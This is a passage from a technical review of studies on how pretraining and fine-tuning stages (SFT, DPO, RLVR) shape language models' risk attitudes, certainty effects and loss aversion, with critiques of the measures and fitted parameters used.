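The model trained for reasoning was far more consistent in every pair. The differences are too large and regular to be accidental, but they don't isolate the effect of training on mathematics. The two Qwen2.5 models have different base models, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct comes from the specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (The paper's results tables drop "Instruct" from its name, which makes it look like the base model that Wang and colleagues tested.) OLMo's reasoning examples also target coding, instruction following and general conversation, according to *Olmo 3*.

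The OLMo pair is evidence against the claim that mathematical training alone is enough to put a model in the reasoning group. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct falls outside that group, even though it learned from the same reasoning traces as the Think version before its own SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues report that both versions went through the same reinforcement-learning stage. Whether a model still works through a problem before answering may matter more.

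The formula predicted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's choice rates almost perfectly when the questions stated probabilities. When they listed outcomes instead, the correlation fell to 0.54 and the sensitivities to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, so the model looked much like a conversational one. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's correlation was still 0.94 with lists of outcomes. Mathematical training may have taught the Qwen2.5 model to multiply the numbers in a question without giving it a general tendency to maximize expected value.

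Imitation could also account for part of OLMo's result. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-R1 is itself in the reasoning group. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier research in which both were more resistant to framing than other models but showed no comparable improvement on other biases. A model trained on their reasoning could learn their way of handling gambles along with their mathematics.

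Asking for an explanation had a smaller effect. Most conversational models followed expected value more closely when the prompt requested one sentence of explanation, but less closely when it requested a brief mathematical one. The prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could easily have chosen first and then justified its choice. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that working through the problem is what matters. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of explaining before and after choosing.

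### Gains, losses and the reflection effect

To measure how choices change between gains and losses, Ge and colleagues calculated frame consistency. If p is the rate at which a model takes a particular option, the score is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

This test concerns reflection, although it is described as a test of framing. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same outcome. The score is highest when a model's choices over losses are the mirror image of its choices over gains, as they are for an expected-value maximizer.

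One example is a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500, where p is the rate of taking the gamble. An expected-value maximizer always gambles when these amounts are gains, because the gamble's expected value is 4,000, and never gambles when they are losses, so its score is 1 − |1 − (1 − 0)| = 1. A chooser with the full reflection effect does the reverse, taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, and its score is also 1 − |0 − (1 − 1)| = 1.

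| How the chooser behaves | Gambles over gains | Gambles over losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Shows the full reflection effect | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always gambles | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Chooses as people did in 1979, with 4,000 and 3,000 | 20% | 92% | 0.88 |

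A model can have high frame consistency if it is perfectly rational, if it shows the human pattern, or if it is guessing. The measure detects models that have the same attitude to risk for gains and losses, which is nearly the opposite of the reflection effect.

This changes the meaning of one of Ge and colleagues' more surprising findings, that people were much less sensitive to gains and losses than conversational models and in this respect resembled reasoning models. But people with a strong reflection effect would also get a high score, as the 1979 percentages do, so the two groups can score alike while choosing opposite options.

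A low score is also ambiguous. Suppose a model always picks the first option. When the gamble comes first, the model gambles over both gains and losses, so its score for that order is zero. When the sure amount comes first, it always takes the sure amount, and the score is zero again. If the researchers calculated the score within each option order, as their definition suggests, a preference for one position could partly explain how sensitive the conversational models appear to be to gains and losses.

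Detecting a reflection effect requires knowing which option a model chose. For the Think checkpoints, the fit is near-perfect, so we can recover the choices from the fitted parameters. At every stage from SFT onwards, these parameters imply that the models choose the 5,000 gamble when the outcomes are gains and the sure 3,500 when they are losses, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Training after SFT did not introduce a reflection effect in these models.

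We can't draw the same conclusion about the Instruct checkpoints, because the fitted formula assumes that choices over losses mirror choices over gains. It uses the same σ and γ for both, so any option it ranks higher as a gain ranks lower as a loss. It could not reproduce the choices of a model that took the sure amount in both cases. The closest fit would set one of the sensitivities near zero, which predicts a 50% choice rate. The two Qwen Instruct models have a β of 0.01 for losses. Ge and colleagues interpret this as near-random choice, but consistent caution over both gains and losses could also produce it. The choice rates for each gamble would distinguish these explanations.

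### Other studies that follow a model through training

Ge and colleagues' study appears to be the only one so far that tests choices between gambles after each stage of training. Several other 2026 studies used similar checkpoints to answer different questions, and some included the base model.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo-3-7B to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They counted a prompt as biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. The share of biased prompts was 17.8% for the base model, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR. These checkpoints belong to the Instruct version, whose β for gambles rose at every stage when the gambles were presented as lists of past outcomes, but not when the probabilities were stated. Most of the added repetition was shallow,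 meaning that the favourite answer changed when the researchers put the question in a different everyday setting. A tuned model can therefore answer one wording of a problem consistently without having a stable preference, which is a reason to be cautious about results from only three pairs of gambles.

Preference tuning can change choices in some areas. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* tracked a bias towards harmless options across the training stages of the larger OLMo models. In the 32B Instruct version, the bias stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. In the Think version, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. The two versions were trained on different preference pairs, and DPO's effect can vary with the pairs used. DPO did not change the Instruct model's choices between gambles, but this result is specific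 to that model's preference pairs and does not show how DPO affects such choices in general.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked how later training changed unintended habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. If choices between gambles respond to later training in the same way, a stage's effect on them in one model would be a poor guide to its effect in another.

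The best evidence about the missing base model comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a much broader comparison. It measured how well models from the OLMo 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families predicted the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. On average, instruction-tuned models did worse than base models by 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning models by 0.14. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

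On that account, base OLMo 3's choices between gambles should be more human-like than the Think version's. But the differences are small and averaged over many kinds of experiment, and tuning improved predictions of human lottery choices in most of the pairs that Shapira and colleagues tested. The base checkpoint is public, and Vo and colleagues got usable answers from it by writing each prompt in a question-and-answer format. Researchers could use the same format to add it to the gamble results, ideally with mixed gambles that could measure loss aversion.

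## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

Comparing checkpoints shows how a model's choices changed after each training stage, but not which data caused the change. Fine-tuning the same model on different datasets can help identify the cause. With ordinary instruction data, the certainty effect varied more between repeated training runs than between datasets. Training that directly targeted a risk attitude had clearer effects, and both SFT and DPO could produce them.

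### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky had earlier found the certainty effect to be stronger in tuned models. Their *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found an exception in OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute. The base model scored 0.00 and its tuned version −0.13, so the tuned model chose the smaller prize less often when that prize was certain. T5's score had risen after tuning, from 0.09 to 0.17.

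OLMo's instruction data came from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between a user and an assistant, and T5's came from Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks with a single question and answer each. To find out whether the data or the base model was responsible, the researchers trained each base model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning. They produced 12 tuned models by training each combination three times and changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the trainable weights.

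To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They then tested the models for 32 biases. Thirty came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, including loss aversion and framing, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias. All the training was instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show the effects of RLHF or DPO.

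The table gives the score from each run, along with the scores of the original tuned models, OLMo-SFT and Flan-T5.

| Base model | Instruction data | Certainty effect | Loss aversion | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 |
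| T5-11B | Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |
| OLMo-7B (original OLMo-SFT) | Tulu-2 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.35 |
| T5-11B (original Flan-T5) | Flan | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

### The certainty effect across training runs

OLMo's reversed certainty effect reappeared in only one of three repeated training runs. When the researchers trained base OLMo on its own instruction data, the score was −0.15 in one run, close to the original −0.13, near zero in another, and a human-like 0.16 in the third. The reversal in OLMo-SFT could therefore be a chance result of a single training run.

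Itzhak and colleagues point out that most of the OLMo models had negative certainty-effect scores and most of the T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they were fine-tuned on. The six OLMo runs average −0.04 and the six T5 runs average 0.09, but this difference is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with six runs of each model. The averages are also close to the base models' scores, 0.00 for OLMo and 0.09 for T5. The 12 runs suggest that instruction tuning had little consistent influence on the certainty effect in either model.

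Variation between training runs matters for every comparison of released models, because developers normally release the result of one run. The usual margin of error reflects the limited number of questions, not the chance that a second run would have produced a different model. In these experiments, the standard deviation between runs with the same base and data ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. Flan-T5's increase of 0.08 over its base is no larger than this variation. Mistral's increase of 0.26 in the earlier study is about twice the typical variation, and the increase of 0.43 from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is more than three times the typical variation. These comparisons are rough, because those models were trained differently and their results may vary more or less between runs.

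### Loss aversion and framing

The loss-aversion scores depended more on the instruction data than on the base model. The six models trained on Tulu-2 scored from 0.02 to 0.31, while the six trained on Flan scored from −0.16 to 0.01. If the data made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely about once in 200 times.

However, the original OLMo-SFT was also fine-tuned on Tulu-2, and its loss-aversion score was −0.02. Either full fine-tuning affects this bias differently from LoRA, or the original run was unusual. The paper also gives no loss-aversion scores for the base models, so it is unclear whether Tulu-2 increased loss aversion, Flan reduced it, or both.

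The benchmark's loss-aversion test also counts ordinary risk aversion as loss aversion, so the higher scores after training on Tulu-2 could mean that its conversations taught the models to prefer safe options in general.

Framing scores depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning dataset. The OLMo runs ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 and the T5 runs from −0.06 to 0.29, with almost no difference between the two datasets. But the original Flan-T5, which had full fine-tuning on the much larger version of Flan, scored 0.44, well above every T5 model in the experiment and also above OLMo-SFT. The experiment's lighter training may have left more of the base model's behaviour intact, and so overstated how much the base model matters after ordinary instruction tuning.

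The size of these scores is also hard to interpret because, for the 30 benchmark biases, the formula divides the change in a model's answer by the larger of the two answers. A move from 1 to 2 on a seven-point scale counts as 0.50, but a move from 6 to 7 counts as 0.14. A model that tends to give low ratings can therefore look more biased than one that gives high ratings, even if both change their answers by one point.

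### How much the base model explains

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases. They represented each model as a point whose coordinates were its scores on each bias, then checked whether models with the same base were closer together than models with the same instruction data.

One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group, its score is

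s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when the grouping explains nothing. The researchers calculated it from the 32 bias scores and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They repeated the scenario analysis on six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. Those models had been trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

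| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model always worked better than grouping them by instruction data. When an algorithm sorted the OLMo and T5 models into two groups without information about their origins, the groups matched the base models with two exceptions, although the grouping was weak (silhouette score 0.10). Measured on the 32 biases, models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer to each other than to models with different data. Neither the base model nor the instruction data accounted for most of the differences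 between models.

The Llama 2 and Mistral check avoids the problem of light training, because those models were fully fine-tuned. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the base model made no difference, grouping by base model would be the best division one time in ten by chance. The check therefore supports the main result but adds little statistical weight.

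An average over 32 biases can also hide exceptions, and loss aversion appears to be one. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models, and the experiment can't show that the biases came from human writing.

### Fine-tuning on harmless, helpful and honest answers

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Shumiao Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. When they combined all three kinds, the model's answers described it as risk averse about 98% of the time, and it invested far less in a risky asset than before fine-tuning.

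The examples came from a public test set with about 60 questions for each of the three principles. Each question had a good answer and a bad one. When a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. The researchers trained one model on each principle and a fourth on all three. They kept a quarter of the questions for testing, which left about 45 training examples for each single-principle model and 135 for the combined one. On the test questions, the combined model chose the good answer at least 95% of the time for each principle, compared with about half the time before training.

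The paper describes this as alignment, but the method was probably supervised fine-tuning on a very small dataset. It was not RLHF. The researchers used the default learning rate and loss function of OpenPipe, a commercial fine-tuning service, and they describe no reward model. They started with a model that OpenPipe had already optimized for fine-tuning, not Mistral's own base model, so the experiment doesn't compare a base model with an aligned one in the usual sense.

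For the self-description, the researchers asked each model 180 times whether it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor, and shuffled the options each time. In the investment question, which they asked 100 times, the model had $10 and could put any part of it into an asset that had a 50% chance of doubling the money and otherwise lost it all.

| Training | Self-description | Average investment |
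|---|---|---|
| None | Mixed | $6.98 |
| Harmless | No risk-averse or risk-loving answers | $5.00 |
| Helpful | Almost always risk-neutral | $4.98 |
| Honest | Mostly risk-neutral or risk-averse | Below $4.98 |
| All three | About 98% risk-averse | $1.82 |

Ouyang and colleagues interpret all four reductions as a move towards risk aversion, but the harmless model's answers don't support that. It invested exactly $5 every time, and none of its answers described it as risk averse. Before fine-tuning, its investments varied widely, with a standard deviation of $3.40. Fine-tuning on harmless answers may simply have made the model invest half the money every time, which is an obvious choice without a strong preference.

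The combined model's shift is too large to explain this way, though it was proportionally smaller with larger sums. Training reduced the average investment by 52% of the money available when the model had $10, 23% when it had $100 and 25% when it had $500.

### What the double-or-lose bet measures

Either loss aversion or general risk aversion can lead a model to invest less in this bet. A model that invests s dollars is equally likely to end up with 10 + s or 10 − s dollars, so its average outcome is $10 whatever it invests. A risk-neutral chooser would therefore be indifferent between all amounts.

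A risk-averse chooser values each extra dollar less than the one before. If u is the value of a final sum of money, then

½ × u(10 + s) + ½ × u(10 − s) < u(10)

for any investment above zero, so the best choice is to invest nothing. A loss-averse chooser with a straight value curve looks at the changes instead:

½s − ½λs = ½s(1 − λ)

This is negative whenever λ is above 1, so the best choice is again to invest nothing. The bet can't measure how loss averse a model is, because λ = 1.01 and λ = 3 both predict investing nothing. No value of λ explains an average investment of $1.82 without another source of variation, such as random choice.

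Adding a fixed sum to every outcome, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their students, would help separate the two explanations. Investing $5 amounts to a coin toss that wins or loses $5. With $20 added, the choice is between a sure $20 and an even chance of $15 or $25, and only a risk-averse chooser would still prefer the sure amount. If fine-tuning made a model reject the first coin toss more often but not the second, that would suggest increased loss aversion.

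In a more realistic test, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the past returns and standard deviations of an S&P 500 fund and a 10-year US Treasury note, and asked them to divide money between the two. With average returns from recessions, the model put 43% into shares before training and 4% after training on all three kinds of answers. With average returns from other periods, it put 54% into shares before training and 35% after. This test has the same limitation, since shares are both riskier and more likely to lose money.

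### Caution or cautious language

The combined model might have learned to sound cautious without acquiring a general attitude to risk. Some of its training examples were refusals of dangerous requests, and an answer such as "risk-averse" is consistent with those refusals. If the model learned to associate being a good assistant with being careful, that could also explain a small investment.

Ouyang and colleagues considered a version of this explanation. They found that only the harmlessness questions were related to risk, yet all the models invested less after training. Their harmless model is stronger evidence against a simple verbal association, because all its training examples came from the risk-related set and its answers never described it as risk averse. The fund allocations also suggest that the combined model used the numbers and had not merely learned to give low figures, since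 it raised its allocation from 4% to 35% when the returns improved.

But the combined model also had about three times as many training examples as the others, so the experiment can't show whether its caution comes from the mixture of principles or the amount of training. A useful control would be a model trained on the same number of examples about something unrelated, such as cooking. Each version would also need several runs, because the cross-tuning results show how much a bias score can change with the random seed.

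When the researchers told the models to be risk-loving, the combined model still invested less than the others. They concluded that the training had created a persistent aversion to risk. But the combined model would also have invested less if fine-tuning had made it less responsive to instructions. The models' scores on a general ability test did not decline significantly, but the test did not measure how well they could adopt a role.

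When a model refused to answer the investment question, the researchers replaced the missing answer with that model's average. This leaves the average unchanged but hides how many answers it is based on, which is a concern because a model trained on refusals may well refuse more often.

The researchers also had the models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict whether each company would increase its capital spending. They scored the answers from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase, and counted both "no change" and "no information is provided" as zero. The average fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 for the combined model, which they describe as excessive caution. A pessimistic model would have had a negative average, so a score near zero suggests that the model rarely predicted a change in either direction.

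### Training towards a chosen risk attitude

Other researchers have trained models to follow a specific attitude to risk. These experiments can show whether fine-tuning can change choices between gambles and whether the change carries over to new problems. They don't show that ordinary preference data has the same effect, because the training labels come from a formula or an assigned personality, not from people's judgments of chatbot answers.

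In the second half of their study, Wang and colleagues used six versions of utility formulas to choose between pairs of lotteries. They then trained the six models they had profiled earlier to reproduce those choices, using the same labels for SFT and DPO.

One target was prospect theory with the 1992 medians of 0.88 for the value curve and 2.25 for λ. Unlike the earlier profiling, this target apparently used a $500 reference point for gains and losses. A $300 prize would then count as a $200 loss, so λ would affect the choices even though every lottery pays a positive amount.

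| Model | SFT, two lotteries | DPO, two lotteries | DPO, four lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 89.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.2% | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4% | 89.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 88.9% | 78.5% |
| The formula itself | 94.7% | 94.7% | 83.9% |

The percentages show how often each model made the same choice as the target on new problems. Even the formula scores below 100% because the researchers added random variation to the labels. DPO did better than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not improve agreement with the target, so the models needed training to adopt it.

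A model that chose the lottery with the higher expected value might also agree with many of the labels from a prospect-theory target, so agreement alone doesn't show that a model has become loss averse. Researchers could test for loss aversion by fitting the loss-aversion parameter λ to the trained model's choices on mixed gambles.

There is better evidence that training can change whether a model is generally risk averse or risk seeking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO toward a moderately risk-averse target, which would value an even chance of $100 or $200 at about $141, and its choices then matched that target on 92.2% of new problems. When it was trained toward a strongly risk-seeking target, which would value the same gamble at about $179, the match was 98.3%.

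The learned attitudes carried over to choices between four lotteries, although the models had trained only on pairs. Accuracy fell for every model in the table, partly because the four-lottery problems were harder for the formula too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the formula on both tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference grew from 2 points to 11.

Training on lotteries had a weaker effect on other decisions about risk. Wang and colleagues gave DPO-trained models a questionnaire about taking risks with money, health, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained to seek risk was the most willing to take financial risks and rated risky situations as less dangerous. The models differed much less on the other topics.

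Buchanan and Foster had a more precise target. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose between investment portfolios according to the formula

V = μ − b × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and b is the degree of risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, the researchers used the formula to calculate how strongly one option should be preferred, then trained the model to assign matching probabilities. They note that this differs from preference tuning based on human comparisons.

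Before training, the model's estimated risk aversion was 0.009. The two training targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045. Buchanan and Foster call the second target "more risk averse", but it is half the model's original level, so both versions of the training aimed to make the model less risk averse. For example, at its original level the model would prefer a 4% return with a standard deviation of 10% to a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, but at either target it would prefer the second portfolio. Buchanan and Foster report that the trained model's choices matched both targets with high precision. The formula has no separate term for losses, so the result concerns only risk aversion.

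### From statements about risk to choices between gambles

Wang and colleagues trained models on problems similar to their test problems, as did Buchanan and Foster. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained models on statements about risk and then tested them on numerical gambles. Their approach is closer to ordinary preference tuning, where any effect on gambles would have to come from training on other kinds of text.

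The researchers used 400 descriptions of fictional people, such as a young software engineer who trades shares. A model classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the researchers then paired a statement that matched this label with one that did not. For a risk-loving person, the preferred statement might describe the thrill of gambling and the rejected one a liking for safe options. They applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had both already been instruction-tuned and preference-tuned. The "base" models in the paper are these tuned models before the additional DPO.

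For the test, the models played new characters with different attitudes to gains and losses. They compared each gamble with seven sure amounts, and the researchers fitted prospect-theory parameters to the models' answers. The table gives the fitted λ before and after training. It also gives the value Llama's fitted formula assigns to a sure loss of $200, calculated from λ and the exponent for losses.

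| Character's attitude to risk | λ, Llama | Value of a $200 loss, Llama | λ, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks it over gains and losses | 0.42 → 0.16 | $177 → $112 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
| Seeks it over gains, avoids it over losses | 0.53 → 0.74 | $235 → $223 | 1.05 → 1.07 |
| Avoids it over gains, seeks it over losses | 0.31 → 0.13 | $186 → $97 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| Avoids it over gains and losses | 0.32 → 0.55 | $179 → $211 | 1.03 → 1.09 |

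The values of λ don't measure loss aversion, though all eight moved in the intended direction and Liu and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the method works. The sure amounts were spaced logarithmically between a gamble's two outcomes, which is possible only if both outcomes are gains or both are losses. The test therefore can't have included mixed gambles, and λ should have cancelled out of every problem.

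It did not cancel because the fitting method compared the output of the value formula directly with a sum in dollars. A sure loss of $200 should come out as $200, but the second-to-last column shows that the formula gives $177 for Llama's first character even before training. In these fits, λ and the exponent together describe how large a sure loss the model would accept to avoid a gamble, so neither is meaningful alone.

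When we combine λ and the exponent, Llama's results still show a shift for three of the four characters. After training, the two characters who seek risk over losses accepted much smaller sure losses, and the most cautious character accepted larger ones. The second character changed only slightly, and in the wrong direction. OLMo's λ and exponent moved in opposite directions and almost cancelled out, so the value of a $200 loss stayed between $200 and $203 for every character. Unless the training also changed how OLMo weighted probabilities, it had almost no effect on the model's choices over losses.

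Training barely changed the exponent for gains, which moved by less than 0.01 for Llama and by about 0.0001 for OLMo. This difference between gains and losses is unexpected because the DPO data contained general statements about liking or avoiding risk. The study's results, which come from a single training run per model, can't explain it.

The test prompt also told the models to base their decisions on the character's attitude to risk, so Llama may have become better at acting out a description without changing how it chooses when it has no role. To detect a change in its default attitude, researchers would have to give it the same gambles without describing a character, both before and after training.

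## Loss aversion in tuned models measured without a base model

Mixed gambles are the direct test of loss aversion, but few comparisons of models before and after tuning have used them. Researchers have instead given them to chat models that were already tuned. The results show whether loss aversion is present after tuning, but not whether tuning changed it. If a tuned model shows no loss aversion, its base model may have shown none either, or tuning may have removed it.

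If a tuned model weighs losses and gains about equally, we can conclude without testing its base model that training has not left it with a human-like aversion to losses, at least on the gambles tested. Two 2026 studies found this roughly equal weighting in most of the models whose choices were orderly enough to measure.

### Coin tosses with a possible loss

Marks and Vollberg tested nine tuned models in June 2026. Each model had 30 runs with different sums, and in each run it made 90 choices between a coin toss and a sure amount. In a third of the choices, the toss could win one sum or lose another, and the sure amount was £0. Possible losses started at £0.20, and gains ranged from about half the loss to three times the loss, up to a maximum of £12. For losses of up to about £6, this range includes the point at which most people would switch from refusing the toss to accepting it.

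The researchers fitted a version of prospect theory with separate exponents for gains and losses to the mixed gambles. Under this formula, a toss that wins G or loses L is exactly as good as nothing when

G^α₁ = λ × L^α₂

where α₁ is the exponent for gains and α₂ the exponent for losses. The gain that a model requires therefore depends on the exponents as well as on λ. Llama 3.1 70B had a λ of 1.027 and exponents of 0.222 and 0.220. For a possible loss of £4, the right-hand side is 1.027 × 4^0.220, or about 1.39, and the gain that matches it is £4.45. The model wants 11% more than it risks, although its λ suggests only 3%.

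The table gives this break-even gain, calculated from the fitted values, next to each λ. The share of choices predicted comes from fits to all choices in that task, including those with only gains or only losses.

| Chooser | Study and task | λ | Gain needed to risk £4 | Choices predicted | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Marks and Vollberg, coin tosses | 1.03 | £4.12 | 95% | Yes |
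| Grok 4.3 | Same | 1.08 | £4.19 | 93% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Same | 1.08 | £4.29 | 94% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | 1.19 | £4.43 | 87% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Same | 1.05 | £4.43 | 93% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Same | 1.04 | £4.51 | 92% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Same | 1.03 | £4.45 | 73% | No, weak fit |
| GPT-4o mini | Same | 0.88 | £2.05 | 76% | No, weak fit |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Same | 1.59 | £7.44 | 62% | No, weak fit |
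| Kimi K2.5 | Same study, stock trading | 1.01 | – | 89% | Roughly, simpler formula |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | *Sparks of Rationality*, coin tosses | About 1 | – | – | Roughly, different formula |
| People | Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | About £8 | – | Roughly, different formula |

The figure of £8 for people comes from the students' direct answers, which were about double the possible loss.

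The lowest and highest λ values, 0.88 and 1.59, come from models whose choices the formula predicted poorly. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value, so its λ below 1 probably reflects a general readiness to gamble, whereas Llama 4 Maverick was generally reluctant. Without the three models that the formula fit poorly, λ ranges from 1.03 to 1.19, and the models would need a possible gain of between £4.12 and £4.51 to risk losing £4.

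Even this small premium may not reflect loss aversion. When the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, eight of the nine models usually chose the sure option. These ties included problems with only gains or only losses. This preference alone could raise λ slightly above 1, as it did for GPT-5-nano in the stock-trading task.

In most of the other choices, the better-fitting models usually picked the option with the higher expected value. Five of them (all except Claude Sonnet 4.5) took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude's rates were 84% and 11%.

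### A grid of 100 gambles

*Sparks of Rationality* used every combination of a gain from $5 to $14 and a loss from $5 to $14, in whole dollars. The models accepted or rejected each coin toss under several wordings, with the order of the two options randomized. The researchers then fitted the logistic choice rule with an added constant, b₀:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b_G × G + b_L × L))

and calculated λ as −b_L / b_G, which is how many extra dollars of gain make up for one extra dollar of loss. With reasoning switched on, two sizes of Qwen3 had a λ of about 1.

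This grid is good at detecting human-like loss aversion, because a model as loss averse as people would reject almost every gamble, but it could not measure the degree of loss aversion precisely. Someone with a λ of 2.25 and a linear value function would accept only four of the 100 gambles: a gain of $12, $13 or $14 against a loss of $5, and a gain of $14 against a loss of $6. Someone who maximized expected value would accept 45 and be indifferent to another ten.

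The constant b₀ makes this λ slightly different from the one that Marks and Vollberg estimated. Suppose a model accepts a toss only when the gain is at least $2 more than the loss. Each extra dollar of loss then requires one extra dollar of gain, so λ is 1, and b₀ accounts for the $2. A formula without a constant would fit the same refusals with a λ above 1. A model can therefore have a λ near 1 by this method and still be generally reluctant to gamble.

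The method failed for several models that answered without reasoning. Their coefficients were unstable, and some implied that a larger possible loss made the model more likely to accept. λ can then be negative, which is meaningless as a measure of loss aversion. The researchers interpreted these results as the models failing to understand the task. They also plotted results for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, but the paper's text gives no λ for either.

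The study mainly tested the effect of emotion. Adding a fear signal to Qwen3-4B's internal activations raised its λ to about 1.5.

*Sparks of Rationality* also tests for the endowment effect, which does not involve gambling. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, and the standard explanation is loss aversion, since giving up the object feels like a loss. All the tested models did the reverse. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell items such as mugs and notebooks for $5.17 but would pay $7.89 for them.

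A chooser with no loss aversion should name similar buying and selling prices, so a lack of loss aversion would not explain the reversal. To test whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, the researchers described the item as an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. The average selling price was $4.13 with this prompt and $3.84 when the prompt said the owner wanted to get rid of the item. Both were far below the buying price. The researchers suggest that tuning for helpfulness leads models to name a fair price instead of a self-interested one, but this is a conjecture because they did not test a base model.

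### What moves the estimates

The company that made a model explains little of the spread in λ. OpenAI's three models ranged from 0.88 to 1.08 and Meta's two from 1.03 to 1.59. Each company's outlier was a model with a weak fit.

How the choices were presented had a larger effect on at least one model. Marks and Vollberg tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano in three ways and fitted a simpler formula with one exponent to all the choices in each condition.

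| Presentation | λ, Kimi K2.5 (95% interval) | λ, GPT-5-nano (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per prompt | 1.07 (1.06 to 1.08) | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.01) |
| Earlier questions and answers in view | 1.18 (1.07 to 1.31) | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.07) |
| All choices in one prompt | 1.28 (1.19 to 1.39) | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) |

Kimi's λ rose by about 0.2 between the first presentation and the last. The choice of formula made a smaller difference. When Kimi saw one choice per prompt, the formula that used only the mixed gambles gave 1.05, and the one that used all the choices gave 1.07. The content of the prompt also changed how loss averse a model appeared when Yechiam and Tarabeih gave abstracts to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5.

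Fitting methods can matter much more in comparisons between studies. Someone who demands a gain twice the possible loss has a λ of 2 with a straight value curve, but only 2^0.222, or about 1.17, with an exponent of 0.222 for both gains and losses. The low exponents in some of these fits therefore bring λ closer to 1 than a straight curve would. The break-even gains avoid this problem, and they still show that the models with good fits need much smaller gains than people do to accept a possible loss.

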